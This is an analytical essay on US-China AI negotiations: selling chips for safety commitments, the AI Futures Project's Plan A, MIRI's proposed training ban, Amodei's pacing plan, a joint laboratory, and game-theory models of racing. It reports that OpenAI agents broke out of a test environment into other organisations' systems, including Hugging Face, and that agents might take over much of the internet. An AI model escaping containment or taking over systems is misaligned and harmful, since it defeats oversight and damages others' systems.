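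China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to hold China back in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Stan observes that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy, but the ministry's complaint applies to the entente strategy in general, because the measures meant to persuade China that it cannot win also give it reason to doubt that the winner would share the benefits.

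## Should chips be sold in return for safety commitments?

The United States should probably not sell chips in return for general promises of safety, because China already has its own reasons to test AI models and Washington would struggle to tell whether it was testing them well. A better case exists for a small sale, delivered in stages, in return for a promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, because anyone can download a published model and check whether it breaks the promise. But Beijing has shown little interest in the chips that Washington is willing to sell, and several prominent American specialists oppose the trade, including some who want looser chip controls.

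### What each side would give

Washington could ease its controls on finished chips, chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory. Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted looser limits on the memory as part of a trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times story. The limits hold back Huawei's AI chips, so easing them would serve China's goal of self-sufficiency better than a shipment from Nvidia would. Washington would keep some control because Huawei needs new memory for every chip it makes, though Huawei could stockpile it.

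In return for chips, China could promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to stop its companies from releasing models that fail, and to tell the US government about serious incidents.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is a prominent advocate of the trade. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, he proposed an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow open weights. The United States would loosen its chip controls as a "sweetener". Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 and would not drop them without getting something in return. But he thinks they have left China only six months behind, and that Washington would therefore give up little by loosening them.

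Mallaby changed his mind during an eight-day book tour of China, where people kept bringing up AI safety before he did. He admits this is weak evidence. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up AI development.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials complained about the export controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Chinese scholars now tend to treat chips as a sign of American good faith rather than offering safety commitments in exchange for them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks, but says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. It objects to the US government's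 share of the revenue and to testing on American soil, which raises fears of tampering. A chips-for-safety deal would add safety commitments to these conditions.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University asks for much less. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before they meet. She does not make lifting existing ones a condition for the talks.

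### The arguments from Carnegie and Brookings

Scott Singer (2026) rejected the idea most bluntly. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment essay published just before the Beijing summit, he wrote that any chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024". He also considers a grand bargain that broadly ended AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He says little about the trade's flaws and argues mainly that Washington no longer needs it, because China has begun to take extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results were similar to his company's.

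In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the AI dialogue should involve no negotiation. They say Washington should not even consider selling China stronger chips in return for limits on Chinese open models. Nor should American officials use the talks to press for such limits, since Beijing would see this as a way to hold its companies back. Their model is the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for taking that position, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

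People's views on chip controls do not predict whether they support selling chips in return for safety commitments. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, calls the controls "a policy of the past", while Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants them tightened, but both want to keep them out of the safety talks. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, McGuire reasons that a longer lead in AI would let the United States choose the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

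### Chips outlast promises

Washington cannot recall chips after China breaks a promise, though delivering them in small batches would limit the loss. The loss also becomes relatively smaller as China's total computing power grows. At the end of 2025, 100,000 H200s would have equalled about 5% of that total, but if it grew 2.5-fold in a year, they would equal 2%. McGuire counters, according to Mallaby, that a shortage of computing power will hurt China more as models grow, so the controls will matter more than today's six-month gap suggests.

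Some of what China would give is also permanent. A laboratory that has learned to test whether a model can help design a pathogen will still know how even if the deal collapses. But one published model is enough to undo a limit on releases. If China took the chips and a Chinese company then published a dangerous model, Washington could not get back the chips or the model.

### Would China do it anyway?

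China has done some safety work without receiving any chips for it. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies promised to check their models for severe dangers and be open about what the models can do (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

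Trading chips for safety work might make that work worse. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the safety problem keeps changing, so only people who really want to solve it will make progress, and a half-hearted concession to another country "simply won't work". He thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in making such a concession. The trade would also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures it already planned so that it could bargain with them later.

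But self-interest has not led Chinese companies to do much about safety. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI showing that only five of the ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Self-interest may also lead a government to prevent harm only within its own borders. Mallaby suggests that China could restrict a dangerous model at home while letting companies export an open-weight version, which would mostly disrupt Western networks.

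The three promises therefore differ in how much they would be worth paying for.

| Promise | Would China do it anyway? | Could Washington check? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | To a large extent | It could see the results, but not how hard the testers had tried |
| Report incidents | At home, probably; to Washington, less likely | Only if someone else noticed the incident |
| Not publish dangerous models | Uncertain | Yes, by downloading and testing what companies publish |

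Sheehan's objection applies strongly to selling chips in return for safety tests, where effort matters and is hard to observe. It applies much less to selling them in return for keeping dangerous model weights off the internet, which a government can do without enthusiasm. Beijing might do that without being offered chips, too, since its officials have already discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

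It is late to start trading chips for safety commitments, because a deal could now cover only models stronger than those whose weights are already public. Mallaby warned in May that an open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos would mean trouble. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which British testers found about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5.

### Would safety become hostage to trade?

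Thorbecke wants to keep the safety talks separate from economic competition, because the risks threaten both countries regardless of tariffs. If Washington promised chips in return for incident reports, a trade dispute over soybeans could stop the reports when the two governments trusted each other least.

Keeping safety talks separate from chip sales would not fully protect them from other disputes. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, although no agreement linked the two. AI and trade are also hard to separate while officials discuss both in the same consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports they did in September.

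A more serious reply from supporters of a trade is that Beijing will see safety talks as containment if it gets nothing in return. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, has warned of this. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control and criticised countries for "overstretching the national security concept". Paul Triolo argues that technical talks become harder when Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. Mallaby calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Americans should try to imagine being the target.

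So far this fear has not stopped the two governments from talking. They issued the nuclear statement while strict chip controls were in force, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington filed its rule on rented chips. But neither event required China to limit anything, and it is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. The fear of containment may matter much more once Washington asks China for a major concession.

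Chips would also probably not calm the fear, since Beijing already limits imports of H200s to avoid depending on the United States. A quiet period before each meeting, which Xiao suggests, would require Washington to give up far less than a chip sale would and might reassure Beijing more.

### A conditional sale, step by step

In a deal invented here as an example, Washington offers China 300,000 H200s over two years. It also drops its 25% charge and lets a laboratory in a third country test the chips. These concessions would meet two of the Fudan article's complaints. China acts first at every stage, and the chips follow within a month.

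| Month | What China does first | Chips delivered | Running total | Share of China's computing power at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names one body to test models and agrees on the tests with CAISI | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1% |
| 6 | Shares the results for its five leading developers | 50,000 | 75,000 | 4% |
| 12 | Reports serious incidents and keeps models that fail the tests unpublished | 75,000 | 150,000 | 8% |
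| 18 | The same | 75,000 | 225,000 | 11% |
| 24 | The same | 75,000 | 300,000 | 15% |

The two sides set the pass mark just above the abilities of models that anyone can already download, because restricting those models would be pointless. Deliveries stop if a Chinese company publishes a new frontier model that has not passed the tests, even without proof that the model is dangerous. A late incident report only delays the next delivery by three months.

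Suppose a company publishes an untested model in month 14. China keeps 150,000 chips and loses the other 150,000. Beijing may say that the company acted alone, so the agreement lets deliveries resume after six months if Beijing punishes the company. The threat of a stop can discourage such a breach, but the model stays on the internet whether or not deliveries resume.

Washington's threat to withhold chips also ends with the last delivery in month 24, after which China could publish whatever it liked. An agreement with no end date, in which each year's chips depended on China's conduct the year before, would avoid this but would also send China more chips.

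Month 0 may be the hardest step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that in both countries the people who can test frontier models lack the authority to make decisions about them. CAISI has the most expertise in the US government, but companies work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. China could fairly ask why it should promise to hold back models that fail when no US body can promise the same.

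Washington might also want each chip to report its location, to show that buyers had not passed it to China's army. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says this requires no kill switch or hardware changes. Beijing would probably still object, since it has already summoned Nvidia over supposed security flaws in the H20 chip.

### Small agreements instead

Critics of the trade prefer several narrow, independent agreements. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, a September essay in Foreign Policy, Singer (2026) places this approach between two American camps. One wants full treaties, although the United States and China cannot yet agree on which risks are most serious. The other thinks China will cooperate only when it is desperate.

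Singer would start with exchanges on how to evaluate models. American and Chinese experts would compare general approaches, such as how to test more models for more dangers, but would not share the exact methods they use to make a model misbehave. They could begin by going through a report that American evaluators have published on an incident that worries both sides. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Xiao adds that an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain the agents.

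Sheehan takes a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". On what to share, he argues that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it.

Singer proposes crisis management as the next step. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident channel before the September summit between Trump and Xi, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

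Singer also wants both countries to invest in verification tools now, so that they can make more credible promises later. Some of this work is already under way without any deal between governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could cooperate on verification.

None of these steps would stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, and that is the one thing a chip sale might prevent. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. In Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, Robert Wright argues that "surgical" cooperation will not be enough, and that the two countries also need deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, through which each would learn informally what the other was doing. Such ties would take many years to rebuild, whereas officials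 could compare test methods at their next meeting.

The small agreements would also supply much of what a chip sale needs, including shared tests and a Chinese body with the authority to apply them. Washington could therefore try these agreements first and decide about chips later. But waiting would weaken the offer, because an H200 will be worth less to China each year as Huawei makes more chips of its own.

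## Could both countries agree to hold back?

The United States and China might agree to limit their own AI development, but China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it in second place, and the United States has shown little interest in giving up its lead. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the most detailed plan for mutual restraint, estimates a 5% to 20% chance that its plan or something like it will happen. More modest proposals would be easier to agree on but would slow AI much less.

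### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, became famous for a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence ends in disaster. The sequel, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and sets out the group's Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but not prevent it. In *AI 2040*, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

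The deal starts with the two countries and eventually includes every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each government regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and can check what the others are doing.

The main rule bars companies from letting AI systems speed up AI research without limit. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how this would work. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training and selling models, but in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on the models' abilities. Both countries would raise the ceiling together, by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best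 human experts. Companies would then use vast numbers of these expert systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause would continue.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Publication would help weaker companies catch up. The authors want this because they fear that a few companies will control the best AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that outsiders could identify dangerous training methods, and developers could then stop using them.

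Even under these limits, the scenario projects economic growth of about 85% in a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Governments ration computing power so that the economy at most doubles each year, partly to keep the two countries level. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would rise about ninefold in a decade, since (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.

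### Data centres within a rival's reach

A long slowdown could make a later race more dangerous, because both countries would keep accumulating chips. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed, developers would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, it would be about ten times larger after two and a half years and about a hundred times larger after five.

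Plan A would therefore let each country disable the data centres that the other had built since signing. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China might build in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's new chips without killing anyone or attacking its territory. Both would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

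Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, objects that the plan would still build up "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly use for dangerous research if the rules failed. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team accepts that the plan would be easier to enforce if it limited chips more and algorithms less. But this change would also give up some of the growth that makes the plan attractive.

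Another gap is how the two governments would decide what is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage of the scenario in which American regulators want to ban a training method and Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president phones Xi, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique argues that the deal then only provides a way to share information, and that raw power settles everything else. A ceiling on abilities has to be defined by test scores or something equally precise, and two leaders who had to haggle over every increase could easily fail to agree.

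Kokotajlo thinks haggling is unavoidable. In an interview excerpt published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project, but the two countries' staffs constantly discussed who would do what and when. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, and Washington and Beijing do not yet agree that uncontrolled AI is a common threat.

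Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the two governments carry out the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave very little time to negotiate.

### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, wants to stop much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. The proposed agreement would halt progress, for decades if necessary, before AI could automate AI research.

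The agreement sets its limits in the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Up to 10²², developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned.

A recent frontier training run took about 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and would also have been illegal. The limit is low in physical terms too. An H100 chip does about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, and perhaps half that in practice, so reaching the limit takes

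10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁹ chip-seconds.

A thousand H100 chips would reach the proposed limit in less than 12 days, so governments would have to track groups of chips far smaller than today's giant data centres. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the parties could change it later.

Governments would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored sites and track every new one. People could still run today's models on these chips. The agreement would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, presumably including research on ways to train powerful models on ordinary computers.

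The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other countries could join later. According to Scher and colleagues, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. The two would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused. As a last resort, they would disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

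The paper acknowledges several drawbacks to such an agreement. The world would give up useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead. The paper concedes that the political will for an agreement does not exist, and suggests building up to one in stages.

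| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and China |
| Who regulates | Each government, in view of the others | Each government, under a joint council |
| Main limit | A rising ceiling on abilities, then a pause at top-expert level | No training above 10²⁴ calculations |
| AI research | Companies publish it | Governments ban the dangerous parts |
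| New chips | Many more, in monitored data centres | Tracked and monitored |
| Superintelligence | Around 2040 | Only when it is safe, perhaps after decades |
| If the deal fails | Rivals disable each other's new data centres | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Economic terms | Access to AI for all members, a share of the wealth, a cap on growth | Access to AI infrastructure |

The two groups are closer than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project includes the MIRI agreement in its scenario as an option called Plan S, and in a forum discussion of the project's announcement, a team member wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The main difference is how long each group expects an agreement to last. The AI Futures Project fears that any deal will break down within a few decades, so it wants to use the time quickly.

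### Slowing down without stopping

According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in August 2026 asking for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it. In his essay the following month, Amodei pointed to AI's growing role in its own development and to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

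Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

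He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to work on alignment. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down two days earlier, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. But after Xi's visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

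The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds an outline for an American law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". It also announces that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a pause impossible and undesirable, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The Plan A team replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors are not waiting. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.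 He would have the United States pause AI research at once to show Beijing that it is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research but go as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asks for much less. In September 2026 he told Fortune that even an agreement on "some shared standards and testing" would be a wonderful accomplishment (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). The News International's *Altman* (2026) describes his idea as closer to a shared checklist than a sweeping treaty. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns, share research, and explore what else they could agree on.

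A checklist would not slow anyone down by itself, but it could lead to limits that would. If both governments used the same test for, say, an AI system's ability to improve itself, they could later agree that no company's system should exceed a certain score.

### One laboratory for both countries

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, think restraint is the wrong aim. Their paper *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter". Building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means losing new medicines and industries.

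One proposal for a grand bargain starts from the fact that a model costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader shared every new model with its rival, neither would gain a decisive military advantage. But either country could secretly keep a better model for itself. The proposal is therefore to merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and give the new laboratory enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. Each country would adapt the resulting model to its own politics and values.

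Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to divide the computing power that runs finished models roughly equally. By the rough estimates used earlier, the United States had chips equal to 14 million H100s at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million. Dividing all the chips equally would give each country the equivalent of 8 million, so the United States would hand over the equivalent of 6 million, ten times the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong. Even if only half of all chips ran finished models, the transfer would be five times the stockpile.

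The joint laboratory would reassure both countries only while it remained the best in the world. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would have good reason to try to overtake it, and a secret military project might do so undetected. To keep the laboratory ahead, the two governments would have to hold their own companies back, but the laboratory is supposed to make that kind of restraint unnecessary.

### The benefits people would have to wait for

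A slowdown would delay cures as well as dangers. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Alexander replies that Plan A's "slow" world would still progress much faster than most people expect, with a cure for cancer by 2035. He also admits that the argument depends on AI being as powerful as he thinks, and says he is wrong about everything if it would only have produced some useful inventions in the 2040s.

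That reply does not help the MIRI agreement, which would stop AI from becoming much more capable. Its supporters can point out that companies have barely begun to use the models they have. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at its present abilities, it would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Even so, some people would die of diseases that a better model might have cured. The agreement is worth those deaths only if the danger is as great as its authors believe.

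### The American lead

Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leaders in AI will shape the rules for everyone else. Plan A would deliberately end the American lead by having companies publish their methods and letting others catch up to the ceiling.

The plan's defenders answer that a lead of a few months is too short to make superintelligence safe, and that winning is worthless if nobody can control the result. Kokotajlo adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they rely heavily on American progress. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research.

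But if AI turned out to be fairly easy to control, the United States would have given up a real advantage over its main rival to avoid a danger that never came. How much weight people give this risk depends largely on whether they are more afraid of uncontrolled AI or of a dictatorship that controls it. The same disagreement divides supporters and critics of the entente strategy.

### Who would control the brake?

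Critics fear that a slowdown would give too much power to whoever ran it. The media scholar David Karpf opposes letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A limit on speed would suit a company in front. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he objects more to the choice of regulator than to the slowdown.

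Governments could abuse the same power. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think a race would create more. Plan A similarly predicts that a race would leave one to three companies in control of most of the world's work. It argues that publishing research would let the public see which values developers were putting into their models.

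But under Plan A the American and Chinese governments would still decide how capable everyone's AI could be. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that AI was aligned, governments would give it the final say over a few matters such as nuclear launches, so that it could stop a leader who tried to start a war for no reason. This seems to conflict with Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

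### What if progress slows anyway, or gets cheaper?

A treaty to slow AI would be unnecessary if progress stalled without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a slowdown before 2030 plausible. In that case, Plan A would do little harm, because nobody would reach its ceiling and Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring would add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The MIRI agreement would do more harm, because its ban on large training runs would apply from the first day. For now there is little sign of a slowdown. Kokotajlo says that AI has overcome, within a couple of years, every barrier that critics named, and Amodei sees progress speeding up.

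Other critics worry that Plan A would not slow research enough. One participant in the forum discussion expects someone to discover and publish a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which no treaty about data centres would cover. He wants governments to stop AI researchers from sharing their discoveries, which is almost the opposite of what Plan A requires.

A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that enormous improvements have rarely come from projects with little computing power. Plan A would also try to slow the improvement of algorithms. A defender of the plan adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another asks what would stop the American or Chinese government from secretly using a very efficient method if only those two governments knew of it. These are good answers to the demand for secrecy,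 but the danger remains, because a rule that makes companies publish their research would spread such a method faster if somebody found one.

### Would restraint be enough to bring China in?

How much China gains from a slowdown depends on its form. Suppose China is four months behind, and both countries cut their rate of progress to a third on the same day. China would then need 12 months instead of four to reach the present American level, although the gap in ability would be unchanged. If both countries instead agreed to a ceiling on ability, the United States would stop when it reached the ceiling and China would eventually catch up.

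| Proposal | What it offers China economically | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Access to advanced AI and a share of its wealth | Ends at the ceiling |
| MIRI agreement | Continued use of existing AI | Stops growing |
| Amodei's pacing | Nothing, and chip controls stay | Lasts, and may lengthen in months |
| Altman's checklist | Nothing | Barely changes |
| Joint laboratory | Half of the computing power that runs models | Ends |

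The MIRI agreement lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback, but its ban on training could partly preserve that lead. American companies could keep using models that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. This might not matter much to Beijing, since the best Chinese model is only about three months behind.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) now argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to severely restrict trade to push Beijing into a mutual deal, which would make trade a threat rather than an incentive. Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and it has already withstood one round of American tariffs above 100%.

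Alexander thinks Plan A might appeal to China even without tariff cuts or chip sales, because Chinese leaders share some of their American counterparts' fears about AI and a country that is losing a race benefits from an enforced tie. The *Qiushi* article on the dangers of an intelligence explosion is some evidence of those shared fears. But Beijing has not proposed limits of its own, and the history of arms control may discourage it. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

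Restraint alone could therefore be enough to win China's agreement if the deal let China catch up, because the United States would be giving up its lead. It would probably not be enough under Amodei's version, in which China would slow down while the United States kept both its lead and its chip controls. Washington would then have to offer something else that China wants.

Under a deal that ended the American lead, the United States would give up more than China would, so the question would be what China should offer rather than, as usual, what to offer China. Congress might ask what the United States was getting in return besides safety. China could offer a guaranteed supply of rare earths and magnets, or factories in the United States. None of the main proposals for mutual restraint makes such an offer a central term.

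## Could either side detect and answer cheating?

The United States and China could probably detect a large secret AI project in time to respond, but they might miss a small one. They would have less time to respond as chips accumulated and algorithms improved. Tariffs would be too slow to stop a serious breakout, and the fastest responses could start a war.

### When holding back pays

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a country might cheat. Suppose each country can race to build superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

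| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose both governments believe that a race has a 10% chance of producing a superintelligence that nobody can control, and that each country would lose 20 if this happened, whoever built it. The expected loss is 10% × 20 = 2, so each country's payoff falls by 2 in every cell where at least one of them races.

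| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if China races (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once both governments put the danger above 5%.

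In a stag hunt, each country will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Here the confidence it needs is 1 divided by the expected loss, which is 50% if the danger is 10% and 33% if it is 15%. Leaders who fear superintelligence more can therefore accept less certain verification.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real race is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". The paper borrows two assumptions from people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack first. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control,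 the few people in charge of it could seize power at home.

In one example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

Another of their examples shows that fear of superintelligence is not enough by itself to stop a country from building it. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will build one. It would hold back only if something, such as inspections, reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

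The argument also works only if both governments believe in the danger. If Washington puts it at 10% and Beijing at 2%, China's expected loss in the tables is only 0.4, and it gets 3.6 by racing alone, compared with 3 by holding back. Inspections would then reveal China's cheating to Washington but give China no reason to stop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do not take the loss of control very seriously yet and think time is on their side.

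### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause serves a country's own interests. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both sides, while a country that pauses for safety has none. Pausing makes it less likely to win. For two equally capable rivals, holding back is the best answer to a rival that also holds back if

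C ≥ ½ × W × (1 − e^−B) / 0.15 − 1

where *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser (from 0 to 1), and *B* is the boost from racing. *B* equals 0.15 divided by a measure of how uncertain the technology is.

In their winner-takes-all case, *W* is 1 and *B* is 1.5, so *C* must be at least 1.6. Applying their second formula to the same case, a country would pause even while its rival raced if *C* were at least 8.9. Equal rivals therefore face one of three situations:

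- **Below 1.6:** both race.
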